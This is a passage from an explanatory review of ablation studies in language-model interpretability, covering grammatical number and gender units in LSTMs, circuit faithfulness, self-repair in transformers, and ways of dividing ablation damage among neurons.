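Across six collections of questions, removing the top 1% of units never did significantly more harm than both controls, which removed the bottom 1% and a random 1%. On a collection of 4,914 mathematics questions, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top or the random ones.

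This result may be explained by how the researchers ranked units, which was by the signed value of t. A unit with a strongly negative t responds more to the comparison condition, which for mathematics was easy arithmetic (sums and differences of numbers between 1 and 20, compared with 100 to 200 in the hard condition). The bottom units may therefore respond strongly to simple arithmetic, and a model that loses them could well do worse at mathematics. The result would be very strange if these units were the least active or least involved in the task, as the paper describes them. Units with a t near zero would have been a better control for lack of involvement.

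The contrast used to select the top units compares two conditions that both involve arithmetic, so it removes whatever they share and keeps the response to larger numbers. A unit essential to all addition would not be selected, because it would be equally active in both conditions.

This limits what the study implies for syntax. The two sentences of a minimal pair differ much less than the stories about beliefs differ from those about photographs, and BLiMP has 1,000 pairs per contrast, while the belief test had ten stories of each kind. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a similar t-test on BLiMP to select units and found that ablating them did more harm than ablating random ones, so selecting units by comparing their responses to contrasting sentences can work for grammar.

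Two of the problems do apply here. First, minimal pairs also remove what the two sentences share, so they can miss units that the model needs for every sentence, grammatical or not. Second, ablating the arithmetic units harmed performance on belief questions more than ablating the belief units did, and tests on mathematics alone would not have revealed this. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured accuracy on BLiMP, so their results cannot show whether ablating the agreement units would do as much harm to arithmetic.

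### Necessity and sufficiency

Every ablation described so far tests whether a set of neurons is necessary, that is, whether the model does worse without it. A set is sufficient if the model can still do the task when researchers ablate everything else. Neither property implies the other. If two neurons both store whether the subject is singular or plural, either may be sufficient for agreement, but neither is necessary while the other remains. A neuron that every computation in the model relies on is necessary for agreement but not sufficient.

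*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* argues that studies which test only necessity can miss relevant units, because removing part of a mechanism is enough to break it. It looks instead for circuits, which are small sets of model components and the connections between them that are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

To test a circuit for agreement, the researchers run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but give everything outside the circuit the activations it had on "The key on the cabinet". They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

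F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_intact − m_corrupted)

m is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. Suppose m is 0.6 in the intact model and −0.6 when the whole model receives the sentence with "key". If m is 0.42 when only the circuit receives the correct activations, the faithfulness F is (0.42 + 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.85. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

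They did this for five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, and five functional ones, which require reasoning or knowledge. The formal tasks included agreement, gendered pronouns and the plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and tracking which object was in which box. They ran all ten on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

If language models had a single region for grammar, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with each other and few with the circuits for functional tasks. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. They also measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks.

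| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Circuits for two formal tasks overlapped only slightly more than circuits for one formal and one functional task, which gives little support to the idea of a grammar region. For comparison, the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43.

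Faithfulness on other tasks separates formal from functional tasks better. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from individual neurons. But a typical circuit for one formal task recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another, so a set of neurons that suffices for agreement would probably not suffice for syntax in general.

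Every circuit also contained all of the model's feed-forward blocks, so ablating a whole block would damage both agreement and knowledge of capital cities. Individual neurons within a block can be more specialised, but this overlap shows that a part of the model can easily be necessary for grammar without being specific to it.

Nobody has reported a test of sufficiency for the neurons that Duan and colleagues selected. One could keep the 467 neurons in GPT-2 at their values for "The keys on the cabinet", set all the others to their values for "The key on the cabinet", and see whether the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is". It might well not, because the circuits built from neurons contained roughly a quarter of the model on average, and 467 neurons are only 5% of GPT-2's total. The models and tasks were different, however.

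A positive result would also prove less than the word "sufficient" suggests. The neurons outside the set would still process a grammatical English sentence with the same words, apart from one *s*, so they would supply everything the two sentences have in common, including the information that a verb should come next. The selected neurons would be sufficient only to convey that the subject is plural.

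## From a set of neurons to a single neuron

Ablating 467 neurons together in GPT-2 raised perplexity sharply, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. One neuron might account for the whole increase, while the other 466 contribute nothing. Or two neurons might both store whether the subject is singular or plural, so that the model can use either and perplexity rises only when both are ablated.

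| Neurons ablated | Loss added if A does everything | Loss added if A and B back each other up |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| All 467 | 2 | 2 |

The joint ablation gives the same 2-nat result in both cases, and it would also do so if every neuron contributed equally, at about 0.004 nats each. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ablate smaller groups, down to single neurons.

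### Two number units in an English network

The best-known single-neuron ablations come from LSTMs. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells, one per unit. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an English LSTM with two layers of 650 units. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The test sentences ranged from the easiest, where the verb directly followed the subject ("the boy greets the guy"), to harder ones where a noun of the other number came between them ("the boys near the car greet the guy").

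On sentences like the one about the boys, zeroing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, about the level of guessing. When the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural, zeroing unit 988 cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%. Each unit mattered for only one grammatical number, and zeroing any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy on the harder sentences to chance.

Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how these units operate. At each word, an LSTM updates a memory cell by the rule

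new value = f · old value + i · candidate value

where f and i, the forget gate and the input gate, are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes. In "the boy near the cars greets", unit 988 stores a value for "singular" at "boy". While the network reads "near the cars", i stays low and f stays high, so "cars" does not overwrite the stored value. The unit then passes the value on just before the verb, through weights that favour singular verb forms over plural ones. This makes the ablation result much easier to interpret, because the unit's behaviour explains why losing it harms agreement.

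On the easiest sentences, zeroing any single unit did little harm, because other units also store number. Those units switch to the number of the latest noun, so they are reliable only when no other noun comes between subject and verb. Testing only sentences like "The author laughs loudly" would have suggested that neither 776 nor 988 mattered. Even a test set drawn from real text, with many kinds of sentence, revealed only unit 776. Zeroing it lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

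### Italian and French

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* repeated the experiment on Italian. Removing the most important unit, number 815, caused the drop in accuracy from 0.94 to 0.75 mentioned earlier, on sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb. Accuracy stayed well above chance, so other units must have carried part of the information.

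To find out how many units had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance, the researchers ranked all 1,300 by how much zeroing each one alone harmed performance, then zeroed the top one, the top two and so on up to ten. They did this in 20 Italian models that differed only in their starting weights. On the same kind of sentence, average accuracy reached chance after two units were zeroed, and three were enough in every model. When the researchers zeroed more units, accuracy fell below 50% because the models now defaulted to the singular.

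Grammatical gender gave a similar result. In "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective has to match the masculine "ragazzo", not the feminine "donna". Removing three of the 1,300 units lowered average accuracy to 0.56 for masculine subjects and 0.52 for feminine ones.

In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) replicated the finding in eight French LSTMs of the same size. Removing single units lowered accuracy by more than 40% in some sentences where a noun of the other gender intervened. The number of critical units per model is unclear, because the paper gives it as one to five in the abstract, two or three in the results section, and one to three in the list of units by model.

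In the French models, agreement worsened far more with feminine nouns than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the masculine is the models' default. If so, a unit that encodes gender can look irrelevant when tested on masculine nouns, because the model produces the masculine form without it. Test sentences therefore need to include cases where the default answer is wrong.

### Why transformers may be different

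Sukumaran and colleagues leave open whether transformers contain units like these, and the architecture gives some reason to doubt it. An LSTM has to carry the subject's number through its memory cells past every intervening word, so a single cell can become indispensable. In a transformer, attention can retrieve information about the subject directly from the subject's position, in several layers and through several heads. Every layer also adds its output to the same running vector, so many neurons can contribute the same information.

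Model size may also matter. The LSTMs had 1,300 units, whereas even the small version of GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons that could share a feature. Qin and colleagues found small groups of neurons in transformers whose removal is catastrophic, but the damage affects everything the model does.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (June 2026) is the study mentioned earlier in which removing one grammar-related unit barely changed the predictions. In it, Mark Oskin trained a transformer language model with 125 million parameters, in which a quarter of each feed-forward block's parameter budget goes to units that compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B". A few of these units have a readable meaning, including one in the first layer that separates frequent function words and punctuation from content words. Removing this unit, or reversing one of its two inputs, changed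 the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

Oskin then removed the corresponding direction from the layer's output. A direction is a fixed combination of hidden dimensions, and many neurons can write along the same one. If x is the layer's output and u is a vector of length 1 along the direction, the ablation replaces x with

x′ = x − (x · u) u

For example, if x is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). If 100 neurons had each contributed 0.03 to the first coordinate, zeroing one would have reduced it from 3 to 2.97, whereas removing the direction reduces it to 0.

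Removing the direction that separates function words from content words raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. The ratio was 228 for another readable unit, which responds to sentence boundaries. Oskin takes this as evidence that the single units are redundant, not unused.

The ratios alone do not show how large the damage was, since 148 times a very small increase can still be small. As with random neurons, a fair control would also match the variance, because removing a direction along which the layer's output varies widely tends to do more damage, whatever the direction represents. The result comes from one small model with an unusual architecture.

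### Why small effects can add up to large damage

In the same model, the effects of separate ablations added up to less than the effect of a joint one. Zeroing the logical units one layer at a time produced loss increases that summed to about 3.5 nats, but zeroing them in all layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats. Much of the joint effect was general damage, since zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary neurons in each layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

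Such a gap can arise even if no neuron compensates for another. Suppose a model chooses only between "laughs" and "laugh", and 100 neurons each add 0.03 to the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Together they add 3, which raises the probability of "laughs" from 50% to 95%.

| | Log-ratio | Loss on "laughs" | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 0.049 | |
| One neuron ablated | 2.97 | 0.050 | 0.0014 |
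| All 100 ablated | 0 | 0.693 | 0.645 |

The 100 separate rises in loss add up to only 0.14 nats, less than a quarter of the rise from ablating all the neurons together. When the model is confident, slightly weakening its preference barely changes the loss. The log-ratio does not understate the effect in this way. Each neuron lowers it by 0.03, and the 100 reductions add up to exactly 3. For single neurons, a researcher should therefore record the change in log-ratio as well as the loss.

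### Self-repair

Redundant neurons are already active before the ablation and continue as before, whereas in self-repair, later parts of the model change their output because of the ablation.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a model with 7 billion parameters that completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of the most probable next token. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more than before. In one example, layer 20 partly compensated for the ablation of layer 18. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the most probable token's logit, also lowered it less.

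McGrath and colleagues found such compensation even in a model trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so teaches the network to cope with their loss.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the effect at a smaller scale by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

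Researchers found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the attention head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair involves no replacement of the lost function. Before computing the scores, a transformer divides its running vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a component usually makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else in it slightly larger. If S′ is the value after ablation, the correct token's score changes by

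(S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution

If the score is 10 and removing a head that contributes 0.5 shrinks the vector so that S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Rescaling alone therefore restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this effect restores about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

The choice of replacement value affects the rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S fell in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head could raise the score of the correct token, although the head had been promoting that token. Zero ablation can therefore understate a component's importance as well as overstate it.

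In another mechanism, later neurons cancel part of what earlier components wrote. Suppose an early neuron adds 1.0 to the score of "laughs" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Zeroing the early neuron also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron restored at least 10% of the ablated head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

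Cancellation also occurs in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running vector. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Their interventions showed that the later layer adjusts this correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output. An ablation that weakens one layer's output should therefore also weaken the next layer's correction.

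They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it does not explain a weak single-neuron effect there, and they did not test Pythia. Rushing and Nanda observed repair by individual neurons in both GPT-2 and Pythia, but only after removing whole attention heads. One neuron usually contributes much less than a head, and later layers may respond more or less strongly to its loss.

### What a null result leaves open

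Ablating a neuron may have no measurable effect because the model doesn't use it, another neuron supplies the same information, later layers compensate, or the test sentences don't require the information it carries. A null result supports only the claim that the model can do without this neuron on these sentences while the rest of the model is intact.

Researchers can narrow down the explanation by measuring the neuron's direct contribution to the scores. If this contribution is large but ablation changes little, the model is probably compensating. They can check this by repeating the ablation with all later layers, including the factor S, held at their original values so that they cannot respond. If the score then falls by the full contribution, the model was compensating. This check does not work for a neuron that supplies information to later layers, because holding those layers fixed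 also blocks its normal effect.

Rushing and Nanda point out that incomplete repair rarely hides the most important components, because a few matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Ablation is more likely to misclassify borderline components.

### Dividing the damage among 467 neurons

Four procedures can assign each neuron in a set a share of the joint damage:

- **One at a time:** ablate each neuron alone and record the damage.
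- **Leave one out:** ablate the whole set except one neuron, and record how much damage this prevents.
- **Growing the set in rank order:** ablate the top neuron, then the top two, and so on, crediting each neuron with the damage it adds.
- **Shapley values:** grow the set in every possible order and average the damage that each neuron adds. This method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players.

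The table shows the credit each procedure gives to A and B when the joint damage is 2 nats. It also includes a case where the model needs both neurons, for example because A detects the subject's number and B passes it on. In that case, removing either neuron does as much damage as removing both.

| Procedure | A does everything | A and B back each other up | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | A 2, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |
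| Leave one out | A 2, B 0 | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |
| Rank order, A first | A 2, B 0 | A 0, B 2 | A 2, B 0 |
| Shapley | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |

Ablating one neuron at a time misses backups, and ablating all but one misses neurons that work only in combination. Using both procedures distinguishes these two cases from neurons that act independently. But if the model works as long as any two of three neurons remain, both procedures give all three zero credit. If neurons are ablated cumulatively in rank order, each neuron's credit depends on the ranking. A ranking by single-neuron damage, as in the Italian study, puts backups near the bottom. Shapley values do not depend on any one order and add up to the joint damage, but they do not distinguish backups from neurons that work only in combination.

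The costs differ enormously. Counting one pass over the test sentences with one group of neurons ablated as a run, the 467 neurons require:

| Procedure | Runs |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 467 |
| Leave one out | 468, including the joint ablation |
| Rank order, one neuron per step | 467, plus 467 if single ablations supply the ranking |
| Rank order, doubling the set each time | 10 |
| All pairs | 108,811 |
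| Shapley, exact | about 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ |
| Shapley, 1,000 random orders | about 467,000 |

With 20 sentences from each of BLiMP's 67 sets, 467 runs process about 626,000 sentences, which is feasible for a model as small as GPT-2. A thousand random orders would require processing about 626 million sentences. The resulting estimate of A's share in the backup case would have a standard error of 0.03 nats, because A is credited with either 0 or 2 nats in each order.

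Shapley values become practical to compute when researchers divide the credit among groups of neurons. If the selected neurons in each of GPT-2's 12 layers form one group, there are 4,095 combinations of groups, few enough to test them all by ablation. This would show which layers account for the increase in perplexity, and researchers could then examine single neurons in those layers.

None of these procedures corrects for a bad replacement value, so an outlier dimension would receive a large share of the effect whether or not it carried grammatical information. Single-neuron results also need a control. The LSTM studies on Italian and French compared each unit with all the others in the network, which in GPT-2 would take 9,216 runs. A random sample of several hundred unselected neurons would need far fewer runs. The largest of 467 effects will look large partly by chance, so researchers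 should measure it again on new sentences.
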